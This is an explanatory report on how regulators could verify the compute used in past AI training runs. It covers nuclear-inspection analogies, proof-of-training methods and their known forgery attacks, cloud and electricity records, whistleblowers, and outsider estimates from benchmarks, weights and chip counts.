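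Inspectors compared the plant's operating records with its accounts and calculated how much enriched uranium it could have made. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The declared stock already included the uranium from these weapons, although the government had not revealed its origin. The IAEA expanded its team to investigate the weapons programme as well. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), written by three of the agency's officials, describes the work.

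The agency concluded that the declared uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced, and found no sign that the declaration was incomplete. This did not prove that nothing was missing, because any estimate of a plant's past output has a margin of error. Other governments accepted the result largely because South Africa had cooperated fully. It had kept the plant's records, let its staff answer questions and allowed inspectors to visit sites they had not planned to see.

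North Korea made its declaration on 4 May 1992. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had extracted all of it in 1990, in a single round of reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel). The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the process, and by July they had found inconsistencies. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and that the plutonium and waste could not both have come from the single round North Korea described.

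Inspectors can estimate when plutonium was last purified by measuring how much americium-241 it contains. The isotope plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. The agency's analyses pointed to several rounds of reprocessing, which meant that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

The samples did not show how much more, and the IAEA could say only that the undeclared amount might be "grams or kilograms", which could be enough for a laboratory experiment or for a bomb. To narrow it down, inspectors asked to visit two sites that they believed held nuclear waste. At one, North Korea had let them see only the visible part of a building, and later information suggested that the building also had an underground level. North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military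 and that the agency had used information from another country. It also called the inconsistencies a fabrication.

On 12 March 1993, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. North Korea handed over 18,000 pages of reactor records in 2008, but Reistad and colleagues say little is publicly known about what came of them. As of September 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace, inspectors had not had access to any North Korean site since April 2009. Physical evidence had exposed the false declaration within months, but inspectors would have needed access to establish the true amount.

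### How plutonium differs from computation

An auditor of past AI training would have more records to examine than these inspectors had, but much less physical evidence.

| | Plutonium | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| What remains afterwards | The material itself, until someone uses it or it decays | The weights and any records the developer keeps |
| Trace in the equipment | Changed isotopes in graphite or steel | No comparable known trace in a chip |
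| Evidence of date | Decay products | File dates, which anyone can change |
| Copying | Impossible | Almost free |
| Disposal | Slow and expensive | Deletion costs nothing, but other copies may exist |
| Records | Often on paper, with gaps from the early decades | Extensive and digital, but easy to alter or delete |
| Length of history | Since 1944 | Since about 2023 for runs above 10^25 FLOP |

The biggest difference between auditing plutonium and auditing training compute is that plutonium stays in a store until someone removes it, apart from decay at a known rate, so accountants can compare what a state made with what it still has. A chip's operations leave no material to measure. An auditor can calculate how many operations a cluster could have performed, but has to rely on records to find out what they were for. Counting copies of a model's weights is no substitute for measuring a physical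 stock, because a developer can have one copy or a thousand from the same training run.

A small percentage error matters in both cases, as it does with unexplained chip-hours in new training. Suppose a company has performed 10^27 operations since it was founded, and auditors can explain 98 per cent of them, about the same share as in the American plutonium account. The remaining 2 × 10^25 operations could train a model the size of GPT-4.

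Physical evidence was valuable in North Korea's case because the government could choose what to declare but could not make its plutonium and waste match the declaration. Inspectors could not use an AI developer's chips to expose falsified logs in the same way. The closest substitute is a set of independent records that would all have to agree, like the radiation and temperature readings at JEEP II. For an AI company, these might include electricity bills and its cloud provider's accounts.

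The short history of large-scale AI training is an advantage for auditors. The American gap comes largely from the decades before 1970, when measurements were poor and accountants worked without computers. Most of the people who trained the first models above 10^25 FLOP are still working, and their companies measured chip use from the beginning. But digital records can disappear faster than paper, and Norway's experience suggests that organisations discard whatever looks least useful at the time.

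AI researchers have mostly looked to nuclear inspections for ways to monitor current activity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that, if governments prepare early, verifying limits on AI hardware need not be harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled. The evidence for this is stronger for declared chips and new training runs than for past training runs, because nuclear inspectors have struggled to reconstruct past production.

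*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. It attributes much of their success to comparing states' reports, the information inspectors collect, and information from other sources, such as news reports and other governments. North Korea's declaration did not match the samples the agency compared it with, and inspectors then used outside information to decide where to look next.

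Krawec rates the feasibility of mandatory inventories of data centre hardware as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them. She considers voluntary reporting by developers more feasible, and a public database of model releases, research papers, patent filings and chip shipments more feasible still, since independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. She proposes the database for monitoring current developments, but its dated records would also be outside developers' control, so future auditors could compare them with a company's account of its past training.

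## Can a finished training run be audited from its developer's records?

If a developer has kept the right files and shares them, an auditor can repeat parts of an old training run and check that they lead to the model's final weights. Researchers have shown that this works on small models. But the files cover only the runs that the developer hands over, so it can leave others out. To find those, an auditor has to rely on logs, bills and people, and the developer controls much of this evidence.

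### Repeating parts of the training

Training consists of many steps. In each one, the software feeds the model a batch of data, measures its errors and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce them. Developers of large models routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. An auditor who has two consecutive checkpoints and the data used between them can repeat the training from the first checkpoint and see whether it produces the second.

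Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. During training, the developer records the starting weights, the order in which it uses the data, and regular checkpoints.
2. The developer gives this record to a verifier, along with the final weights.
3. The verifier chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
4. For each pair, the verifier starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the resulting weights with the later checkpoint.

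Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind for a training record. A company could prove that it had trained a model that someone else claimed to own, and a customer who paid others to train part of a model could check that they had done the work. In both cases, a cheater would want credit for computation it had not performed. Jia and colleagues argue that forging a record takes at least as much computation as honest training. They assume that the forger does not know the random choices made in the original run.

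A developer under a compute cutoff instead wants to understate how much computation it used, and it knows every detail of its own run. Proof-of-learning establishes a minimum amount of computation, but verifying a cutoff requires establishing a maximum.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a harder problem, called proof-of-training-data, in which the developer must show exactly which data produced the weights. A verifier who knows the amount of data and the size of the model can then calculate the training compute. The developer hands over a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier can repeat segments as before. The paper adds two tests that take much less compute than repeating segments.

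One test checks the start of the run. Training begins from random weights and uses the data in random order, and software generates both from a number called a seed. A developer that could choose its starting weights freely might begin a false transcript close to the finished model. Choi and colleagues therefore require the developer to calculate the seed from a fingerprint of the whole dataset, so changing a single bit of the data would change the seed, the starting weights and the data order. The verifier recalculates the seed and checks that the transcript uses it.

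The other test relies on a model briefly remembering the text it has just trained on. The verifier measures the model's error on some of the data from a segment and compares it with the error on similar text the model was not trained on. The difference should be largest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. If the developer invented the checkpoint or took it from another run, the difference won't peak there. This test requires running the model but not retraining it, so the verifier can check every segment and repeat the training only for suspicious ones.

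Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and then tried to falsify the training record. When they joined the start of one run to the end of another, the weights changed abnormally much at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the earlier data. When they invented checkpoints by averaging the weights of two real ones, the memorisation pattern disappeared. The tests even distinguished honest segments from ones in which they had secretly skipped 5 per cent of the data.

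The new tests, using 1 per cent of the data from each segment, took 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, not counting any repetition. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete the tests in about four days. But a training run of that size would be 1.5 million times larger than the GPT-2 run, which used only about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP. The memory effect was stronger in the larger models that Choi and colleagues examined, which is encouraging, though it seemed weaker near the end of training.

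### How many segments to repeat

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier repeats k segments chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

As with chips missing from a register, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a false segment if 1 per cent of the segments are false. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the verifier would need about 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95 per cent.

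The formula does not depend on the length of the run, but the compute needed for each check does. If a developer saved 10,000 checkpoints, the verifier could repeat 300 segments using about 3 per cent of the original compute. With 1,000 checkpoints, each segment would be ten times longer, and 300 checks would take about 30 per cent. But saving more checkpoints takes more storage, and 10,000 of them would fill about 8 petabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. To repeat a step exactly, the verifier may also need the optimiser's state, the running averages used to calculate how far to move each weight.

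As with Cankaya's network taps, the developer must finalize its record before it learns what the verifier will check. In *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking outsourced training, the company doing the training first posts a cryptographic commitment to the whole process. A committee then repeats randomly selected intervals, and the company gets paid only if all of them pass.

Under a compute cutoff, the example in which 1 per cent of segments are false is too optimistic, because one false segment may be enough to hide the excess compute. Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP but wants to declare only 9 × 10^24. It could report the last part of the run honestly and begin the transcript with one false segment that goes straight from random weights to a well-trained model. If the transcript had 1,000 segments, 300 random checks would have only a 30 per cent chance of including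 the false one. The verifier would do better to look for an abnormal jump in the weights, because it can check the entire transcript for one.

### Why repeated training gives different weights

Even an honest developer may be unable to reproduce its own checkpoints exactly. Chips round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Different types of GPU add in different orders because they divide the work differently. The small differences grow over thousands of training steps.

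Verifiers can allow for this by accepting a result that is close enough to the recorded one. In Choi and colleagues' test, the verifier divides the distance between the repeated and recorded checkpoints by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. The segment passes if this ratio is below a set threshold. This tolerance also makes forgery somewhat easier.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way for an auditor to reproduce a training run on a different type of GPU. The developer calculates at higher precision than the model needs, rounds the results after each layer and records which way it rounded in close cases. The auditor then copies those rounding choices. The method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, both when training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters,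 and when fine-tuning GPT-2.

The method made training 20 to 40 per cent slower for the developer and 30 to 70 per cent for the auditor. For GPT-2, storing the rounding choices took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for storing the weights.

Exact agreement also makes disputes easier to settle. The auditor repeats the whole run and compares short fingerprints of the checkpoints with the developer's. If the final fingerprints differ, the two sides compare the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a run with 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons locate the disputed segment, and a judge has to repeat only that segment. But repeating a whole run of 10^25 FLOP would be far too expensive for routine audits.

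Srivastava and colleagues leave training on many chips at once to future work, but every model near the proposed limits has to be trained that way. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report some progress in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. On eight H100s, settings that force a fixed order of calculation slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. But developers often split each layer's calculations across several chips, and the settings available for that arrangement reduce communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent.

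Most past runs probably used neither fixed settings nor rounding records. An auditor would have the best chance of an exact match by using the same type of GPU as the developer, since Srivastava and colleagues could repeat their results on a single type. A preservation order might therefore need to cover a few old chips as well as the files.

### Forged transcripts

Soon after Jia and colleagues published their procedure, other researchers found ways to defeat it. Some created artificial data that would lead from one chosen checkpoint to another when the verifier repeated the training. Others showed that a cheat could falsify so few checkpoints that a verifier on a limited budget would probably miss them.

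Choi and colleagues say their tests stop all the attacks published at the time. For example, the seed rule blocks artificial data because the developer has to fix the dataset before knowing what the weights will be when training reaches each item. They do not claim to have proved the method secure, and they invite others to look for new attacks.

They found it harder to detect extra training. If a developer trains on undeclared data as well as the declared data, the memory test can't detect the extra training because the verifier doesn't know which data to test. Large additions move the weights further than expected, which was visible when Choi and colleagues added 50 per cent more data of the same kind to a segment, or 5 per cent of a different kind. Smaller additions to a few segments could escape detection, and a developer might hide larger ones by secretly lowering the learning rate,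 which controls the size of each step. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) also criticise such statistical tests for their low detection rates on added data.

This weakness matters less for a compute limit than for a rule about what the data contains. A few undeclared documents could violate copyright or plant a hidden behaviour in the model, but they would add almost no compute. To hide half of its compute this way, a developer would have to double the data across the whole run. The verifier could allow for smaller additions by leaving a margin below the limit.

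Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap, because the seed rule requires the developer to fix the training data in advance, and in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data during the run. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude it. An auditor might confirm a recent model's pre-training but have no comparable test for the reinforcement learning that gave it much of its ability.

### Sealing the record during training

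Newer methods create protected records during training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested one on the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The run lasted 100 steps, with a checkpoint every five. The experimenters deliberately misreported the model's error at step 19 and the size of an update at step 35, and skipped an update at step 51. Checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the faults there, but the random audit never reached step 51. Training took about 363 seconds and verification 145, or 40 per cent as long. That share should fall in longer runs, because they need not have more checks.

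Liu and Sharma record a compact summary of the weights at every training step and repeat a random selection of steps. They tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, the method increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. Their records also let a verifier check whether the developer trained on a particular piece of data. The practical version depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines and supposedly cannot be altered by the developer. That may be good enough for their public leaderboard of research models, but a government would be unlikely to trust it on a rival's computers.

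A developer may also refuse to show anyone its data and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that the developer send its transcript to a data centre that both sides trust, which would repeat parts of the run. According to the paper, this should verify practically all properties of the run, including the data and the model's design.

Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the need to hand over the transcript. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to show that it had followed a declared procedure while keeping the model's design secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing techniques would multiply the cost of training about 500,000 times. They propose a much cheaper design that checks only samples:

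1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of its data, its starting weights and a description of the model.
2. During training, the chips fingerprint intermediate results at every step. A device installed by the auditor separately fingerprints the traffic between servers.
3. Once the developer can no longer change these fingerprints, the auditor selects steps and individual results to check.
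4. The developer repeats those calculations on its own chips and produces a proof that they match the fingerprints.

The proofs could also include a running total of operations, so verification would fail if the run exceeded a declared maximum. A developer that secretly trained for more steps would produce more network traffic than the declared run would.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's costs would rise by 2 to 10 per cent, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. They think a working prototype could be ready in about three years, but nobody has built the system yet, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, in which training calculates how to change the weights. They say nobody has done this for a model with even a million parameters. However, Srivastava and colleagues describe a proof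 of training for an image model with 10 million parameters, which took 22 minutes per step. The two statements are probably compatible, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the exact calculations that the chips perform, while earlier systems converted them into a simpler form of arithmetic.

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models. It leaves out reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models and training spread across several data centres. It also relies on sampling, so a single false step could go undetected. If the auditor checked 1,000 steps of a million-step run, it would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of checking the false one.

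### Old runs without a sealed record

Once a training run has finished, its developer can no longer derive the seed from the data, record how the chips rounded, or attach a device to the network. The developer can deposit fingerprints of the surviving files now, but these would show only that the files had not changed since then.

Late fingerprints are still useful if the developer has to submit them before the verifier selects any segments, because a cheating developer would then have to forge the entire transcript in advance. It might have had years to do so. The forgery would be harder if the developer had already released the model or given a copy to an outside tester, because the false transcript would have to end in exactly those weights.

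The verifier's options depend on what the developer kept. To repeat a segment of training, the verifier needs the code, the data order and usually the optimiser's state. The memory test needs only checkpoints and the data used between them, so it is more likely to remain possible. Measuring the jumps between checkpoints does not require the data. If the developer saved only the final weights, none of these tests can show how those weights were produced.

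The best case for an audit is a developer that has published almost everything. The research group EleutherAI released the checkpoints of its Pythia language models and the exact order of their training data. Choi and colleagues used these files to examine models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Around the middle of training, each portion of data left its strongest trace in the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on it, as in their own GPT-2 runs. The pattern was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the smallest one.

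This shows that outsiders can test a finished run without having watched it. But Pythia is an easy case, because EleutherAI had no compute limit to evade and chose to publish its records. Pythia also predates the seed rule, so the tests cannot rule out that a different dataset could have produced the same weights. The largest of the three models also has only about 1/400 as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B.

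### Three claims that need separate evidence

A developer that submits a training transcript to show that a model is legal makes three claims: that the recorded training produced the model's weights, that it used a certain amount of compute, and that no other run contributed to the model. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others.

The tests described so far mainly support the claim that the transcript produced the weights. The evidence could be strong for ordinary pre-training with a sealed record. It would be weaker for an old run with good checkpoints, though still much better than the developer's word. No comparable test exists yet for large-scale reinforcement learning.

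If the transcript is genuine, the auditor can check the compute claim mostly by arithmetic, either by counting the tokens and parameters or by measuring the computation in a few repeated segments and multiplying. An error of a few per cent would matter only if the total were close to the limit. But the result covers only the steps in the transcript, not the compute used for abandoned versions, reward models or synthetic data. If the rule counts any of these, the auditor needs records of them too.

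No transcript can establish that other training runs did not contribute to the model. Two companies could submit identical transcripts of a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. One might have done no other training, while the other first trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, used it to write the training data listed in the transcript, and then deleted that model. An auditor who repeated every step would get the same result for both companies, so even a perfect audit of the transcripts would not reveal the larger run.

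The omitted run might have used most of the company's computing power. A company with 20,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed for two years could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A declared run of 10^25 FLOP accounts for 2 per cent of that. The company may have used the rest to serve customers, but the auditor would need other records to confirm this.

### Logs, bills and electricity

Large clusters use scheduling software to assign jobs to chips. The software's logs can show which account started a job, how many chips it used and when it ended. If the logs are complete, an auditor can try to account for every past chip-hour, as auditors would for new training. These logs are the most useful ordinary record for finding an omitted run, because the developer would have to explain a gap of several weeks across thousands of chips. But the developer normally owns the logs, and can edit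 them or may have deleted them long ago.

Cloud providers hold records that a customer cannot easily change. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain that providers already collect data on their customers' workloads for billing and performance monitoring. A bill for tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them suggests a large training run. A regulator can use the chips and hours on the bill to estimate the most compute the customer could have used for training. To find out how much the customer actually used, the regulator would need more detailed measurements, which the provider may not have kept.

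A developer could divide its work among several cloud providers so that no single bill looked suspicious. An auditor would then have to collect records from every provider. Some developers also own their data centres or have close ties to their provider, so their bills are not independent evidence. European regulators face a further difficulty because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for data to support their declarations.

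For future runs, the provider could sign the records itself. *AIBoMGen* (2026) demonstrates a platform that accepts training jobs from engineers and issues a signed list with fingerprints of the data, settings and finished model. So far, it handles only models for tables and images, which are far simpler to train than large language models.

Electricity use provides another estimate. At roughly one kilowatt per H100, including cooling, the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B would have required about 31 gigawatt-hours. A utility's meter readings could show whether a site used that much, and the developer could not alter the utility's records. But a meter measures the whole site, so its readings cannot separate a training run from other work. They are therefore more useful for ruling out a large run than for proving that one took place.

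### Why matching figures do not rule out fraud

The AI Act requires providers to document the compute, training time and energy used for a model. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators compare estimates of compute based on the chips, the model's parameters and the energy consumption. If two estimates differed by more than a factor of ten, or conflicted with other information from the provider, that would be evidence of non-compliance. The comparison would be easy because the Act already lets the Commission request the information.

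Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot detect fraudulent reporting. The provider supplies all the figures and can falsify them together. In the table, an imaginary developer whose run was the size of Llama 3.1 405B divides each figure by five to get below a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

| Figure | Actual run | False declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 3.12 trillion |
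| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 6.17 million |
| Energy | 31 gigawatt-hours | 6.2 gigawatt-hours |
| Compute calculated from parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compute calculated from chips, at 40 per cent utilisation | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

In both columns, the estimate from chips is about 16 per cent higher than the estimate from parameters, so comparing the two gives the regulator no reason to suspect the false declaration. The comparison is mainly useful for catching honest mistakes and careless lies.

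The regulator could make the audit more reliable by getting one of the figures from someone else, such as the GPU-hours from a cloud provider or the energy use from a utility. The developer's records would then have to match a number it did not control. Comparing declarations from several developers could also expose suspicious claims, such as having trained an unusually capable model with very little data. According to Erben and colleagues, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify training directly. This would not work for a past run, because the chips keep no known trace of it.

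### Employees and whistleblowers

Employees may know about runs that are missing from the files. An auditor could interview engineers separately, ask which projects used most of the cluster in a given month, and compare their answers with the declared runs. Staff could also explain gaps and abbreviations in old logs, as a longtime employee did at the Norwegian reactor. They probably won't remember how many operations a run used, but they may remember that it happened, who led it and where it ran. The auditor could then ask for the bills and files for that run.

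Whistleblowers can come forward before an auditor asks the right question. Erben and colleagues propose letting employees of AI developers and cloud providers report violations anonymously. The AI Act already applies a 2019 EU directive that protects people who report breaches of EU law, but Erben and colleagues leave open whether that protection is sufficient. The protection may be uncertain for old training runs in particular. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 broke no compute limit, so an employee who revealed it might not be reporting a breach unless the company had since made a false declaration.

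Testimony also has weaknesses. Former employees may have a grudge, and current ones may fear for their jobs. A company could also restrict knowledge of a secret run to a few loyal people, so a lack of whistleblowers is only weak evidence that it has declared everything.

### Whether regulators have tried it

It is unclear whether any regulator has audited a finished training run, partly because such an audit could remain confidential. Regulators have had little occasion to do so, since American rules have not required developers to report on earlier runs and the European deadline for older models is not until August 2027. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that enforcement of compute thresholds still relied on developers' own reports about themselves.

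The documents that regulators are likely to request would not let them repeat any of the training. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers keep details of their clusters, utilisation, training time, model design and method of estimating compute. Their list omits checkpoints, the order of the data and the optimiser's state. A regulator with only the listed records could recalculate a provider's declared compute total but could not test whether the run took place as described.

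## Can past training compute be estimated without the developer's records?

An outsider can estimate how much compute a developer used to train a model without the developer's records. The evidence comes from the model's performance, its weights or answers, and the chips the developer could have used. The better estimates are accurate to within a factor of about three, and the worst to within a factor of about thirty. That is enough to rule out a very large training run by a company with few chips, but seldom enough to show whether a model's training compute was just above or below a limit.

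### Working backwards from performance

A scaling law describes how a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls as training compute rises. In a simple form:

L = E + k × C^(−a)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the error that no amount of training would remove. Researchers find the constants k and a by measuring models whose compute they know. An outsider who knows a model's loss can then solve for its compute:

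C = (k / (L − E))^(1/a)

Because a is small, a slight error in the loss causes a much larger error in the compute estimate. If a is 0.15, overstating L − E by 10 per cent makes the estimate too low by almost half.

Developers of closed models rarely publish the loss, so outsiders use benchmark scores instead. Epoch AI collects scores for models with known training compute and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then finds the compute that matches a new model's score on each curve, and checks the result by leaving out some scores.

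These curves are least useful near the top, where large increases in compute barely change the score. Suppose ten times as much compute raises a score from 50 to 88 per cent. If a model's true score is known to be between 48 and 52 per cent, the highest compute estimate is only 1.2 times the lowest. If it is known to be between 95 and 99 per cent, the highest estimate is almost seven times the lowest.

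The curves also go out of date, because newer models reach the same score with less compute. Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of three to six each year (Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of three). After two years, an outsider would have to divide the old figure by 9 to 36, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty before any other error. A new model that matches a two-year-old one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could have used between 5.6 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the outsider could not tell whether it complied with a limit of 10^25.

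Epoch AI reduces this problem by comparing models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But this method requires recent models with known training compute, which few leading developers publish.

### When a better model used less compute

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores worked better when developers used nearly all their compute for pre-training. The share was 90 to 99 per cent when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, according to a post by Epoch AI and contributors to the Google DeepMind newsletter. Since then, distillation and post-training have made it harder to infer compute from performance.

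A distilled model can perform almost as well as its teacher after far less training, so an estimate of its training compute based on its scores will be too high. For DistilBERT, which needed 3 per cent of its teacher's compute, the estimate could be about thirty times too high. Meta also distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger model called Behemoth.

Reasoning training has a similar effect. A curve based on pre-training would imply that o1-high needed far more compute than GPT-4o, although the extra training probably used little. Access to tools can raise scores without any training, so an outsider also needs to know how the testers ran the model.

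The errors can also go the other way. GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Anyone who assumed that the better model used more compute would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

Extrapolating from earlier releases would not have helped to estimate GPT-5's training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend of previous GPT models. A model's performance can also be a poor guide to its training compute. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. xAI's Grok 4 had an exceptionally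 large pre-training run but was not markedly better than smaller models, so an estimate based on its scores would probably have been too low.

### What published weights reveal

An outsider can try the parameter formula on a model with published weights. They can count the parameters, but the formula also requires the number of training tokens, which the weights file does not contain.

The number of training tokens can determine whether a model is legal under a compute limit. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) lists more than 15 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 8B and about 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Both models have about 8 billion parameters, so their files are similar in size. By the formula, Llama took at least 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Qwen about 1.7 × 10^24. If Llama's total was close to that minimum, a limit of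 10^24 would allow Llama and forbid Qwen. For Mistral-7B, another open model, the paper lists the token count as "not disclosed".

Researchers have recovered the amount of training data from a model's weights in one much easier case. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, studied image generators fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Models overfit small collections of images faster, which produces larger changes in the weights. Salama and colleagues fine-tuned models on collections of known size, then classified new models by finding the closest match among them.

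When the possible sizes were 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 images, the method chose the correct one about 92 per cent of the time. But the method relies on overfitting, which would probably be too weak to measure in a large language model, because these models train on trillions of tokens and developers usually repeat much of the data only a few times, if at all. The method also counts images, not the number of times the model trained on each one, so it would not give the training compute.

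Later work has mostly tried to identify the kind of data used in training. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) finds public text that can stand in for a model's unknown fine-tuning data. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mixture of subjects in the training data, with tests on GPT-2-Small. No published method appears to recover the number of pre-training tokens or the compute from a large language model's weights.

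Weights may be better evidence of whether someone has trained an old model further. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes software that detects fine-tuning and identifies which weights changed, with half the error of earlier methods of the same type. So far, the tests have used small models under controlled conditions. If the method works on large models, a verifier could use it to check compliance with a rule that lets owners keep old models but not train them further.

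### Estimating the size of closed models

If the weights are secret, an outsider has to estimate the number of parameters from the model's answers. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) does this by measuring how much text a model has memorized, since larger models memorize more of their training text. Nikolić gave each model fragments of 37 well-known texts, including *Hamlet* and the Bible, and recorded how often it produced the correct next word.

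Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 dense models of known size. When he left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the other 18, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models, he could give only a minimum size. All 16 minimums were correct, but they ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of the true size. The method puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 433 billion parameters at least and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 111 billion at least.

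In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimates a model's size by testing its knowledge of obscure facts, such as the year an institution was founded. A model cannot work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and earlier research suggests that each parameter can hold about two to four bits of factual knowledge. Across 100 models with known release dates, Li found no clear sign that newer ones stored more facts for their size, so these estimates, unlike those based on ordinary benchmarks, need no large correction for better algorithms.

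Li's estimates are still rough. In tests on 93 open models, 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of two of the model's true size, and 86 per cent were within a factor of three. A model trained to refuse many questions will also appear smaller than it is.

A mixture-of-experts model's training compute depends on its active parameters, so it can't be calculated from the model's total size alone. Suppose Li's method puts a closed model at a trillion parameters, with a threefold error in either direction. If the model uses 5 to 20 per cent of its parameters for each token and trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, the formula gives anything from 1.5 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, because all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. Even so, a limit of 10^25 FLOP is near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

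Both methods also assume that the developer is not trying to deceive anyone, but a compute limit would give developers a reason to try. Nikolić warns that a developer could make a model forget popular texts, which would make it seem smaller.

Li's questions can also help show whether two models share some of their training, which may matter more for a cutoff. Models that give the same wrong answers to obscure questions probably do. Without access to the models' weights, Li used this to tell which had been retrained from scratch and which were built on the same base. A verifier could compare a supposedly new model with an old one to check whether its owner had disguised post-training as a new run.

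### Setting an upper bound from chips

A developer cannot perform more operations than its chips could at full speed, so the hardware method gives an upper bound if the outsider assumes full utilisation. The outsider must count all the chips and use their peak speed for the number format used in training. To estimate the actual compute, the outsider also has to guess the utilisation and the length of the run. Erben and colleagues say in *Training Compute Thresholds* that leading runs usually last two to four months and are unlikely ever to exceed a year.

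OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That cluster would perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in two months at 20 per cent utilisation, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in four months at 60 per cent. So even if the number of chips is right, it does not prove that GPT-4's training exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

For the largest developers, the upper bound is now too high to be useful. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's data centres could supply about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the total power capacity the company had disclosed. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips could perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in four months, seven times the highest limit under discussion. OpenAI would be unlikely to use all of them for one run. Epoch AI found from media reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final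 training runs or serving customers.

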